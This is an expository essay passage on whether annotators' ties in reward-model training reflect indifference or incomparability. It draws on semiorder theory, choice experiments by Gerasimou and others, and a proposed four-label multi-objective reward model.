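In the threshold example, a correction worth more than 2 would always break the tie, because only answers within 1 of B's score can tie with it. A developer can't observe what a correction is worth, but two noticeable corrections in a row must together be worth more than twice the threshold.

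Suppose the blunt answer comes in three versions. $A_1$ gets two characters wrong, $A_2$ gets one wrong and $A_3$ gets none wrong. The annotator prefers $A_2$ to $A_1$ and $A_3$ to $A_2$, but finds all three tied with B. Write $s$ for an answer's score and $t$ for the threshold. The two preferences require

$$s(A_2) - s(A_1) > t \qquad s(A_3) - s(A_2) > t$$

Adding these gives $s(A_3) - s(A_1) > 2t$. But the ties put both $s(A_1)$ and $s(A_3)$ within $t$ of $s(B)$, so these two scores differ by at most $2t$. No scale with one fixed threshold can produce these verdicts.

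The proof assumes that the annotator can place every answer equally precisely. But the kind answer is vague, and an annotator may have only a rough idea of its worth. Peter Fishburn analysed this possibility in 1970 by giving each answer $x$ a range of values from $l(x)$ to $h(x)$. The annotator prefers one answer to another only if the first answer's whole range lies above the second's. Fishburn and Trotter (1998), in *Dimensions of Split Semiorders*, call the resulting preferences an interval order, or a semiorder if all the ranges can have the same length.

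Ranges can explain the chain. If B's range is 0 to 10 and the three blunt answers have ranges of 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6, each blunt answer beats the one before it, and all three tie with B.

A longer chain helps only if there is a limit on how much the ranges vary. Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017) give a short proof of a theorem of Fishburn's about such limits in *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths*. If the widest range is at most $k$ times as long as the narrowest, where $k$ is a whole number, no single answer can tie with every answer in a chain of $k + 2$. The chain therefore needs three answers if the ranges are equal, and twelve if they vary up to tenfold.

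### Improving both answers

Suppose B, the kind answer, also contains a small mistake, which B-plus corrects. If the annotator prefers A-plus to A and B-plus to B, but finds A-plus tied with B and B-plus tied with A, then no ranges, whatever their lengths, can explain these judgments.

If the annotator's preferences came from ranges on a single scale, the preference for each corrected answer would require

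$$l(A^+) > h(A) \qquad l(B^+) > h(B)$$

and the two ties would require

$$l(A^+) \le h(B) \qquad l(B^+) \le h(A)$$

Putting the four together gives

$$l(A^+) \le h(B) < l(B^+) \le h(A) < l(A^+)$$

The lower end of A-plus's range would have to be below itself, which is impossible. This double improvement also rules out a fixed threshold, which is the special case where all the ranges have equal width.

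A partial order is a set of strict preferences without cycles, in which preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z. Fishburn proved that any partial order fits ranges on a single scale unless it contains a double improvement. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes had proved in 1958 that a partial order fits a fixed threshold unless it contains a double improvement or a chain of three options that are each tied with a fourth.

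Four answers can be partially ordered in 219 ways. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, report that 207 of these are interval orders and 183 are semiorders. The 12 that aren't interval orders are the double improvement with the answers relabeled. The 24 interval orders that aren't semiorders are chains of three answers, with no preference between the fourth answer and any of them. An annotator whose verdicts avoid both patterns may still find some answers incomparable, but the verdicts are consistent with a single scale and a fixed threshold.

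A reward model misrepresents the double improvement. If a Bradley–Terry model is trained on only these four verdicts, with each tie counted as half a win, its best fit scores both corrected answers 1.1 higher than both originals. It then predicts that A-plus, the blunt answer with one word corrected, will beat B, the kind answer, 75% of the time, although the annotator called that pair a tie.

The double improvement still doesn't prove incomparability, because we could call every tie "indifference" and get a complete ranking without cycles of strict preference, as in the three-option case. But this "indifference" wouldn't mean that the answers are equally good, or even that their scores are close.

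### Random error and mixed tastes

Both proofs assume that every verdict is correct, but real annotators make mistakes. Suppose an annotator follows the Rao–Kupper model with the earlier $\nu$ of 3, A and B have equal scores, and each correction adds 1 to an answer's score. The annotator then picks a corrected answer over its original about 48% of the time and ties it with the other original about 42% of the time. All four verdicts of the double improvement therefore occur together for about 4% of such pairs, even though the annotator is not torn over any of them.

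Repeating the comparisons can nearly eliminate these false alarms. Suppose the annotator makes each of the four comparisons five times. The pattern counts only if they pick each corrected answer over its original all five times and pick it over the other original at most once. The same annotator would meet this standard about once in 35,000 attempts if the errors are independent. An annotator who remembers and repeats earlier mistakes would meet the standard more often.

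Win frequencies can also show whether random error around fixed scores could explain the results. Suppose the chance of winning depends only on the score margin and rises with it. If A scores at least as high as B, A-plus leads B by at least as much as it leads A, so it should beat B at least as often as it beats A. If B scores higher, B-plus should beat A at least as often as it beats B. Random error therefore can't explain the results if both corrected answers reliably beat their own originals but rarely beat the other original.

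But the scores themselves might change. An annotator might favour bluntness on some days and kindness on others. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe models in which a person's preferences vary between occasions, though on each occasion they form an interval order or some other allowed type. For interval orders, the frequencies must satisfy

$$P(A^+ \text{ beats } A) + P(B^+ \text{ beats } B) - 1 \le P(A^+ \text{ beats } B) + P(B^+ \text{ beats } A)$$

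The left side is the smallest possible share of occasions on which the person prefers both corrected answers to their originals. On each of those occasions, at least one corrected answer must also beat the other answer's original, by the proof above. Someone who alternates evenly between bluntness and kindness satisfies the inequality, with 1 on each side. If each corrected answer beats its own original 90% of the time but the other original only 10% of the time, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.2, which changing moods can't explain.

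Disagreement between annotators causes a similar problem in pooled votes. If half the annotators always prefer the blunt answer and half always prefer the kind one, everyone will prefer each corrected answer to its original, but the votes on A-plus against B and on B-plus against A will both split evenly. A developer who reads an even split as a tie will see a double improvement that no single annotator produced.

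Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives a real example from an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If the chance of choosing a snack depended only on its lead on a shared scale, the last figure would have to be above 84%. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the same percentages would appear if everyone had a firm ranking and the rankings differed:

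| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si tested data from this experiment and one on judging the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the results better than difficulty in comparing the options. Some pooled results can't be explained by differing tastes. If people choose x over y and y over z 90% of the time each, but x over z only 60% of the time, no mixture of people with scales of this kind will fit. Having one annotator make all the comparisons is still safer, particularly when the aim is to find out whether that person is torn.

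### Different answers and uncertain values

Repeated votes can't rule out a threshold for noticing differences that grows when two answers are less alike. Suppose A and B both score 0, and A-plus and B-plus both score 0.5. An annotator might notice a difference of 0.2 between two versions of the same answer, but miss any difference smaller than 1 between a blunt answer and a kind one. That annotator would produce the double improvement every time, even though all four answers are on a single scale.

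Research on difficult choices makes this plausible. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes a measure of how easy two options are to compare, based on the ratio of their overall difference in value to the sum of their differences on each quality. Under this measure, similar options are easier to compare for a given difference in value, and a comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect. If the blunt answer leads by 3 in accuracy and trails by 2 in kindness, the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. A correction that adds 0.1 to accuracy and changes nothing else has a ratio of 1. Small-improvement tests therefore combine the easiest kind of comparison, between an answer and its corrected version, with a much harder one.

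If the threshold can vary freely from pair to pair, a single scale can fit any acyclic set of preferences. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, 2017) measures how much the threshold must vary. A difference below a lower threshold never produces a preference, one above an upper threshold always does, and one in between may or may not. The larger the required ratio of the upper threshold to the lower one, the less plausible the explanation. For a chain of $n$ answers all tied with B, the ratio must be at least $(n-1)/2$. A chain of three therefore requires no real variation, while a chain of 21 requires an upper threshold at least ten times the lower one.

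Only a cycle would rule out every scale that scores the usual winner higher in each pair. If the same person had to choose repeatedly and usually picked A-plus over A, A over B, and B over A-plus, no scores could fit all three results. But people can be torn between options without producing a cycle.

Repeated votes also don't rule out uncertainty as an explanation. Suppose an annotator doesn't know whether blunt criticism will help this writer. A is worth 10 if it will and 0 if it won't. B is worth 5 either way, and each correction adds 1. The annotator knows that A-plus is better than A and that B-plus is better than B, but not whether A-plus is better than B or whether B-plus is better than A. They may press "tie" on both of those last two pairs every time, even though one answer in each pair is better.

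Flanigan and Halstead defend epistemicism, which treats hard cases as ignorance about how the options compare. More votes can neither refute nor support that view. When the missing fact is ordinary, a developer can supply it. If the annotator learns that the writer has asked for blunt criticism and then picks A, the earlier tie came at least partly from uncertainty. If an annotator knows everything relevant and still can't choose, the case is a better candidate for incomparability.

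### An annotation design

A developer could test pairs that an annotator has already marked as ties. Each test needs two versions of each answer that differ by one small mistake. The developer can correct an existing mistake, but adding one is often easier. Van Hees and colleagues show that the argument also works with slightly worse options. If A and B were equally good, B should beat a worse version of A.

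The same annotator then makes four comparisons, with a tie option each time.

| Comparison | Annotator with one scale and reliable verdicts | Double improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus against A | A-plus | A-plus |
| B-plus against B | B-plus | B-plus |
| A-plus against B | A-plus in at least one of these two comparisons, or B-plus in the other | Tie |
| B-plus against A | See the row above | Tie |

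The test needs a tie option, because forced choices would turn the last two ties into wins. The screen should show only two answers at a time, because showing A, A-plus and B together could create a preference for A-plus. Van Hees and colleagues mention experiments in which adding a slightly worse version of an option made people more likely to choose the better one.

Five repeats of each comparison would take 20 judgments per pair, so the method is practical only for a sample of pairs. The developer should mix the repeats with other tasks, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, and vary which answer appears on the left.

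Annotators must also notice the mistake. A wrong word stands out between two near-copies but is easy to miss when one answer is blunt and the other is kind. Highlighting the word and giving the correct one in every comparison would help. If an annotator who had called A-plus and B a tie then prefers A-plus, they had probably overlooked the mistake. Highlighting removes one reason annotators might need a larger difference in quality to choose between dissimilar answers, though they may still find it hard to weigh accuracy against kindness.

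If A-plus fixes a serious error, even a torn annotator may prefer it to B, so a broken tie doesn't show that the original answers were equally good. The developer should start with the smallest correction that the annotator reliably prefers to the original answer, then try larger ones. The developer could also test the longer chains by adding several small mistakes to one answer.

Bored annotators could still produce the pattern by picking the corrected version when the difference is obvious and pressing "tie" whenever a choice takes effort. Repeating the comparisons more times wouldn't detect this, because they would do the same each time. Giving annotators a stake in the result, as incentivized choice experiments do, would give them a reason to avoid that shortcut.

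## Choice experiments that separate indifference from indecision

Economists often test people's preferences by letting them keep what they choose, so that a careless answer can leave them with something they like less. In some of these experiments, people could also pick several options, put off the choice or leave it to chance. The researchers wanted to find out whether people's choices can show which options they find equally good and which they can't rank.

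### Why one pair isn't enough

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue that choices can show whether a person is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Under their criterion, if a person is indifferent between two options, both compare the same way with every third option, so anything better than one is also better than the other. This need not hold when the person cannot compare the two.

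Suppose an annotator presses "tie" on the blunt answer (A) and the kind answer (B) to the short-story writer. A third answer, C, is also blunt but fails to mention the unconvincing dialogue, and the annotator prefers A to C. If A and B are equally good, B should beat C as well. If the annotator can't rank B against C, then A and B were not equally good. (The small-improvement test is a special case, in which the third option is a corrected version of A or B.)

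Indifference and indecision can both produce a "tie" between A and B, and only the comparison with C distinguishes them. A developer therefore needs the same person's verdicts on at least three answers to one prompt. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that we can infer from someone's choice of A over B that they find A at least as good only if we assume that everyone has complete preferences, because people who can't rank two options may still pick one.

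Testing with a single third option can still mislead, because an annotator with a tie threshold, who reports a tie whenever two responses are close enough in quality, can give the same three verdicts. Longer chains of answers help to rule this out, as they do in the small-improvement test.

### Three rules for choosing from a menu

The criterion also depends on what people do when they can't rank the options. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) compares three rules for people who may pick several options from a menu $M$. Here $x \succsim y$ means that the person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, and $x \succ y$ means that the person prefers $x$ to $y$.

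Under utility maximization, the person has a complete ranking and picks everything at the top of it:

$$C(M) = \{x \in M : x \succsim y \text{ for all } y \in M\}$$

Under undominated choice, the ranking has gaps, and the person picks every option that nothing else on the menu beats:

$$C(M) = \{x \in M : \text{no } y \in M \text{ has } y \succ x\}$$

Under dominant choice, the ranking also has gaps, but the person uses the first formula. They pick an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and defer if there is no such option.

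The difference shows up when we add a fourth answer, A′, a rewording of A. The second column of the table describes an annotator who finds A, A′ and B equally good and prefers all three to C. The last two columns describe an annotator who finds A and A′ equally good, prefers both to C, and can't rank B against any of the others.

| Menu | Utility maximization | Undominated choice | Dominant choice |
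|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′ | Both | Both | Both |
| A, B | Both | Both | Defers |
| B, C | B | Both | Defers |
| A, B, C | A and B | A and B | Defers |

The first two rules give the same response on the pair A and B but differ on B and C, as the criterion requires. Undominated choice also produces a reversal that no complete ranking can explain. The annotator accepts both B and C when they are the only options, but keeps B and rejects C when A is added.

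However, an undominated chooser's behaviour cannot prove indifference. If this annotator couldn't rank A against A′ either, every choice in the third column would stay the same, because the rule depends only on which options beat which. Eliaz and Ok get around this by assuming that whenever a person can't rank two options, some third option is better or worse than one of them and unranked against the other. Two options that are interchangeable in every choice then count as equally good. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that this assumption doesn't restrict which choices the theory can explain, so choices alone can't test it.

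The assumption also raises to four the minimum number of options needed to show both indifference and incomparability in the same person, although three can be enough to reveal incomparability alone. Gerasimou counted the incomplete rankings that contain at least one indifference and found that none satisfy the assumption with three options, while 54 out of 85 do with four.

Dominant choice separates indifference from indecision more clearly. The person picks both options when they find them equally good and defers when they can't compare them, so a single pair would be enough if we knew the person followed this rule. But another annotator might pick both when torn, or defer out of boredom. Finding out which rule someone follows takes many choices, so adding an abstain button next to "tie" doesn't remove the need for several answers per prompt.

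### Fifty menus of gift cards

Gerasimou tested the three rules on 282 people at the University of St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. Each of the six options was a pair of £10 gift cards for local supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop or restaurants. Every subject saw the same 50 menus of two, three or four options, in random order, and could pick as many options as they liked from each. Half had to pick at least one, while the other half could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

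At the end, one menu came back at random, and the subject's earlier response to it determined the reward.

| Earlier response to the menu | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picked some options and now takes one of them | That option and £2.40 |
| Picked some options and now takes a different one | That option and £1.20 |
| Picked everything | A random option and £2.40 |
| "I'm not choosing now" | An option the subject picks now and £2.10 |

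Someone who finds all the options equally good loses nothing by picking all of them, whereas someone with a favourite would risk getting a worse gift card. A torn subject can pay 30p to defer the choice, but gets no new information in the meantime. Only one menu in 50 counted, so deferring cost 0.6p on average. The incentives don't fully separate indifference from indecision, because a torn subject could also pick everything and leave the result to chance.

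Gerasimou therefore looked for the rule that best fitted each person's 50 responses together. Nine subjects always deferred or always picked everything, which left 273. For each menu, the mistake is the share of options on which the prediction and the response disagree:

$$\text{mistake} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of options in both sets}}{\text{number of options in either set}}$$

If a rule predicted two options and the person picked only one of them, that counted as half a mistake. A computer program searched all of the more than 200,000 possible rankings of the six options, including incomplete ones, for the one with the fewest mistakes under each rule. A rule counted as a good fit if its total was at most 5 out of 50. Simulated subjects who chose at random never had a total below 13.

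In the study's data deposit, Gerasimou (2026) reports that one of the rules fitted about 55% of subjects well. The best fit was utility maximization for 33% of all subjects and incomplete preferences for 22%.

| Best-fitting rule | Had to pick | Could defer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) | 91 (33%) |
| Undominated choice | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 (27%) | 37 (14%) |
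| None | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) | 122 (45%) |

The share of utility maximizers was half as large in the group that could defer as in the group that had to choose. The groups contained different people, but the gap suggests that many people who seemed to have complete preferences when forced to choose would have deferred if they could. Dominant choice was the most common rule in the group that could defer, even though Gerasimou resolved every draw between rules in favour of utility maximization.

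Of the 37 dominant choosers, 30 had rankings that contained both indifference and incomparability. This is the best evidence so far that one person's choices can reveal both and distinguish between them.

The evidence from undominated choosers is weaker. Sixteen of the 23 had rankings that satisfied Eliaz and Ok's assumption and included indifference. But an earlier draft, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), counted any departure from the predicted set as a whole mistake, and only 6 of 19 met both conditions there. The figure for dominant choosers was 30 of 38 in that draft, which is almost the same as in the later version.

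The rule that best fitted a person's choices also often changed during the experiment. Gerasimou split each subject's 50 menus into the first 25 and the last 25. Of the 74 people in the deferral group whose choices fitted some rule well, only 15 had the same best rule in both halves and overall. Seventeen switched from incomplete preferences to utility maximization, and eight switched the other way. Some of this is noise, since 25 menus provide little data for distinguishing three rules. But some people may have worked out their preferences during the experiment, in which case their early deferrals reflected gaps in their preferences that a little thought could fill.

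In a rival experiment, reported in *Identifying choice correspondences*, people chose among four paid tasks and could select more than one. Complete rankings explained 40% of the observed choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences or unnoticed differences explained no more. The study concludes that indifference is widespread. With only four tasks, the experiment had fewer third options that could reveal incomplete preferences than Gerasimou's did.

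### What happens when people have to choose

Gerasimou's two groups also show what happens to an abstention when the button is missing. These are the responses to menus of two options.

| Response to a pair | Had to pick | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Picked both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Deferred | – | 12.0% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the deferrals would have become picks of one option and a quarter picks of both. A developer who removes the abstain button but keeps the "tie" button should therefore expect most abstentions to become votes for one response rather than ties.

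Deferring didn't save subjects time. They took 6.2 seconds to defer on a pair and 6.0 to pick an option. On menus of four, they took 12.7 seconds to defer and 9.0 to pick, so they had apparently looked at the options before deferring.

People who could defer also made more consistent choices. With deferrals left out, 17 of 135 people (13%) made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 5 of 138 (4%) in the group that had to pick. Some improvement is automatic, because skipping a menu can never create an inconsistency. To check for this effect, Gerasimou simulated random choices from the same menus that each subject had answered, and practically none of the simulated subjects were perfectly consistent.

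In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found the same effect with five headsets. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets and picked one from each, though some could defer instead. Deferring cost £1 out of £7 in the first experiment and 50p out of £8 in the second. Changing their mind later cost £4 or £6. One subject in four won a headset, so a deferral cost less than a penny on average.

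In the first experiment, subjects could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they might have deferred to learn more about them. In the second, they learned nothing new. Across both experiments, people who could defer generally chose more consistently, and dominant choice explained their behaviour better than utility maximization did. People who sometimes deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among those who had to choose, indecisive people were more often inconsistent.

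Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found signs that the forced group caught up during the experiment. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this kind of learning directly. They showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, with an option to defer but no feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of subjects chose in line with a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first.

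Once Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for indifference, about a quarter of subjects were consistent across all 75 decisions, and around half of these treated at least one pair of lotteries as equally good. We should therefore expect some reversals on repeated pairs from a person with a complete ranking. But we can't treat every reversal as indifference. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning that doing so would probably "make indifference all-pervasive".

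Data can be more consistent without the judgments being better, because people who defer skip the menus they find hardest, where they would probably have made most of their mistakes. These experiments are good evidence that forced choices on hard pairs are less reliable, but they don't show that an abstain button improves people's choices on the pairs they do judge.

### Letting a fitted model choose

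The experiment in Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022) is the closest parallel to training a reward model. More than 1,300 people compared lotteries whose prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A lottery might pay $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. For each comparison, people could report a preference, say that they were indifferent, or say that they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti fitted a model to each person's answers, leaving out the comparisons where the person didn't know. They then used the model to predict what that person would choose in a comparison the person never saw, and paid them based on the prediction.

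In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two lotteries, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They took longest over these comparisons, and the lotteries tended to be far apart. This pattern fits a conflict between different merits better than a failure to notice a small difference.

Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of the incompleteness. Among people who were sure of their estimate of the chance that the word would be a verb, 36% reported at least one comparison they couldn't make, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probability, the share who reported such a comparison was the same as in the main experiment. Most of the incompleteness therefore seems to come from people not knowing how much risk they wanted, which more facts wouldn't have settled.

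The same people also judged the lotteries without the option to report indifference or say that they didn't know. They violated transitivity far more often in this version, and comparisons that they had marked as indifferent or unrankable accounted for about a third of these violations.

95% of people reversed at least one clear preference between the two versions. Nielsen and Rigotti count this as incompleteness that people reveal indirectly, which is a generous reading, since one slip in a long series is enough. Their stronger evidence is that people most often reversed on the comparisons that other people most often said they couldn't make. If several annotators skip a pair, developers could take that as a sign that the remaining annotators' votes on it are probably unreliable.

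How often people report incomparability depends heavily on what they are comparing. They reported it in 3% of comparisons between these simple lotteries, and deferred on 12% of the gift-card pairs. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the lotteries more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who reported incomparability at least once rose from 39% to 76%. The rate could be even higher for two long chatbot answers, which differ in more ways than two lotteries, but none of these experiments used text.

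### Postponing, flipping a coin and hedging

People can defer a choice for reasons other than incomparability. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, or postpone the decision at a small cost. Enough people paid to postpone that they called preferences "significantly incomplete". But someone with a clear preference today might pay to postpone in case their preference changes.

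Cettolin and Riedl (2015) raise this objection in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* and use coin flips to avoid it in their experiment. A subject picks red or black and can win €15 by drawing a ball of that colour. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A's contents are known, with 100 red balls in the first row and five fewer in each row after that, down to none. In each of the 21 rows, the subject picks an urn or selects "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a coin flip decides.

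Changing the number of red balls in Urn A provides the third options. Suppose someone who wins with red asks for a coin flip when Urn A has 55 red balls and again when it has 45. If both responses meant indifference, an urn with 55 winning balls would be as good as one with 45, but more winning balls are better. Standard theories with complete preferences therefore allow a coin flip for at most one number of red balls.

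About half of the subjects asked for more than one, but hardly anyone did when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment. General carelessness is therefore an unlikely cause, and so is a tie threshold that stays the same for every comparison. A threshold that widens when the options are harder to compare could still explain the difference.

Cettolin and Riedl think these people pressed a button labelled "I am indifferent" because they couldn't rank the urns. If they are right, some annotators who can't decide will press even a precisely worded "tie" button when they have no better option.

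A third reason to let a coin decide is hedging. If you don't know which of two bets is better, mixing them protects you against picking the wrong one, and a person with complete preferences might well want that. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed a mechanism to separate indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. A subject sees two shapes and can bet that the left one or the right one is larger, or choose any mixture of the two bets. For each bet, the subject also states the odds at which they would start to prefer a lottery to the bet. They can give one number or a range, and if the lottery's odds fall inside the range, a coin decides whether they get the bet or the lottery.

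| Reason for mixing the bets | Example of the stated odds for each bet |
|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Hedging | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Incomplete preferences | 0.45–0.55 and 0.45–0.55 |

In the second row, the person values each bet as if it had a 40% chance of winning. One of the two bets must win, so an even mixture wins exactly half the time, and mixing is better than either bet alone.

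Hedging can't explain the last row. Take a lottery that wins 54% of the time, which lies inside both ranges. The person accepts a coin flip between the left bet and this lottery, so the coin flip must be at least as good as the lottery itself. The same goes for the right bet. Anyone who likes to hedge should then also accept an even mixture of the two coin flips. Half the time this mixture gives the lottery, and the other half it gives an even mixture of the two bets, so the chance of winning is

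$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.54) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50) = 0.52$$

A person with complete preferences would then have to rate a 52% chance of winning the prize no lower than a 54% chance of winning the same prize.

Many of the choices in the experiment fitted the standard theory, in which people have one definite estimate of each bet's chance of winning. Common models of hedging almost always failed to fit the rest, and often no complete preferences of this general kind would fit them. Subjects also tended to spend longer on rounds where they gave a range.

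Halevy and colleagues' mechanism rules out more alternative explanations than the deferral experiments, which they criticize because unstable preferences, learning that takes effort, or a liking for flexibility or chance could also explain the results. But they deliberately left out conflicts of taste. Their participants all want more money and are unsure only which shape is larger, so the experiment identifies people who can't rank two bets because they don't know a fact. An annotator torn between accuracy and kindness may know all the facts. Gerasimou's gift card experiment is closer to that case, but it has weaker control over why people defer.

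### From gift cards to annotation

In all these experiments, people's decisions affected what they received. An annotator gets the same pay whichever answer wins and never has to use that answer. A torn gift-card subject may give up 30p to defer because a £20 reward depends on the decision, but a torn annotator charged for deferring would earn more by picking a winner at random, as an indifferent one would. A fee therefore can't separate torn annotators from indifferent ones if they care only about money. A developer would have to rely on annotators wanting to do the job properly.

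Picking every option has the same problem. Subjects who do so risk receiving the gift card they like less, but an annotator who calls two answers equally good takes no such risk.

Rewarding people with the answer they choose would be a weak incentive, even if they had asked the question themselves, because they have already read both answers. The reward would have to be future answers, and Nielsen and Rigotti's design suits that kind of reward. A developer could train a small personal reward model on one user's labels and use it to select the replies to that user's later questions. Falsely labeling an answer "slightly better" would then make the user's own chatbot worse, while skipping the pair would protect them from a trade-off they never accepted.

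Halevy and colleagues object that Nielsen and Rigotti's scheme isn't incentive compatible, meaning that honest answers aren't always the most rewarding. They add that people who want a random choice can't teach the model to make one. The scheme also works only for people who judge answers for themselves, whereas annotators usually judge for someone else, such as the short-story writer, and may be unsure what that person would want. When the uncertainty is about a checkable fact, such as which of two answers contains fewer errors, researchers could instead use bets like those on the shapes.

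Third options are still needed when no payment is involved. Four answers to one prompt form six pairs, and if the same annotator judges all six, a developer can check whether two tied answers compare the same way with each of the other two. Adding the menus of three and four answers brings the total to 11 tasks, compared with Gerasimou's 50.

Even 11 tasks would take a long time, because reading two long answers can take minutes, while a gift-card pair took about six seconds. This design, like the small-improvement test, is therefore practical only for a sample, such as prompts on which annotators often tie or abstain.

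Seeing the same lotteries again made Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects more consistent, but most annotators see each prompt only once. Their first verdicts may therefore show more indecision than they would after some thought. A developer who wants to record only the indecision that remains should have annotators return to the pairs they skipped before those pairs are recorded as incomparable.

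## Reward models with a separate label for incomparability

Annotators may return to the pairs they skipped and still be unable to rank some of them. An ordinary reward model can't represent this because it gives each answer a single score. In July 2026, Drago and colleagues proposed a model that can learn from such pairs. The annotator chooses one of four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model gives each option a separate score for each objective instead of a single overall score.

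The proposal is for agents that learn sequences of actions, such as self-driving cars, but its formulas apply to any two options, including two chatbot answers.

### Four labels and several scores

Take the blunt answer (A) and the kind answer (B) to the short-story writer, with accuracy and kindness as the two objectives. Write $\delta_1$ for A's lead in accuracy and $\delta_2$ for its lead in kindness, which is negative if A is less kind. The model combines these leads in two ways:

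$$S = \delta_1 + \delta_2 \qquad D = \frac{|\delta_1 - \delta_2|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$S$ is A's total lead, and $D$ measures how much the two leads differ. (With more objectives, $D$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences between each lead and the average lead.) The probabilities of the four labels are

$$P(A \text{ better}) = \frac{e^{S/2}}{Z} \qquad P(B \text{ better}) = \frac{e^{-S/2}}{Z}$$

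$$P(\text{indifferent}) = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{Z} \qquad P(\text{incomparable}) = \frac{e^{\gamma D + \beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the four numerators. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how readily the annotator reports indifference and incomparability, and $\gamma$ controls how much a conflict between the objectives matters. The table uses $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$.

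| A's lead in accuracy | A's lead in kindness | A better | B better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 2 | −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |

The total lead is zero in the first two rows, so a Bradley–Terry model that uses only the total would treat two near-copies and a sharp conflict the same way. With separate scores, the most likely label is indifference for the near-copies and incomparability for the conflict.

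The model can also produce the double improvement, which no single scale with a fixed threshold can explain. If we start from the second row and a correction adds 1 to both of an answer's scores, the most likely verdict on A-plus against A is that A-plus is better (47%). But A-plus against B and B-plus against A each have a 78% chance of the label "incomparable".

In the last row of the table, A is more accurate than B and just as kind, yet the most likely label is "incomparable". This happens because $D$ grows whenever the leads differ in size, even if neither is negative. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.71 to prevent this. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a win for A is the most likely outcome in the last row (40%, against 30% for "incomparable"), and the conflict in the second row is still labelled "incomparable" 53% of the time. With three objectives,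 $\gamma$ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to meet all their requirements, and with four or more, no value meets them all.

A lower $\gamma$ also lets a large advantage on one objective outweigh a small disadvantage on the other. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a win for A becomes more likely than incomparability once A's lead on one objective is about six times its deficit on the other. An annotator can therefore prefer an answer that is far more accurate but slightly less kind, and still find two answers incomparable when the differences are similar in size.

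### What the labels can determine

With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the model reduces to Davidson's model of ties. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, two equally good answers then tie 45% of the time. If we keep the label but have only one objective, $D$ is always zero, and incomparability is a second kind of tie with its own frequency. The model therefore needs at least two objectives to distinguish annotators who are torn from those who are indifferent.

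Adding objectives makes training harder. The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of the reward margin, so it has no local minima, other than the global one, where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of the four labels can have a convex loss for every label if it meets some basic requirements. Under these requirements, the most likely label must be "indifferent" when neither option is ahead on any objective, a win when one option is far ahead on every objective, and "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on a different objective.

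In the example, the loss on a pair marked incomparable is 1.54 when A and B score equally on both accuracy and kindness. It falls to 0.20 when A leads by 2 on either attribute and trails by 2 on the other. The loss is higher between these two solutions. The label doesn't show which one is right, and choosing the wrong one for a pair can conflict with what other pairs require.

If training settles on a suboptimal solution, more data may not help. Adding data shrinks only part of the proven upper bound on the remaining error, and the rest is proportional to the share of incomparable pairs. The actual error may be much smaller than this bound. The result also matters less for chatbots than for the simple reward functions that the proofs assume, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights even with ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

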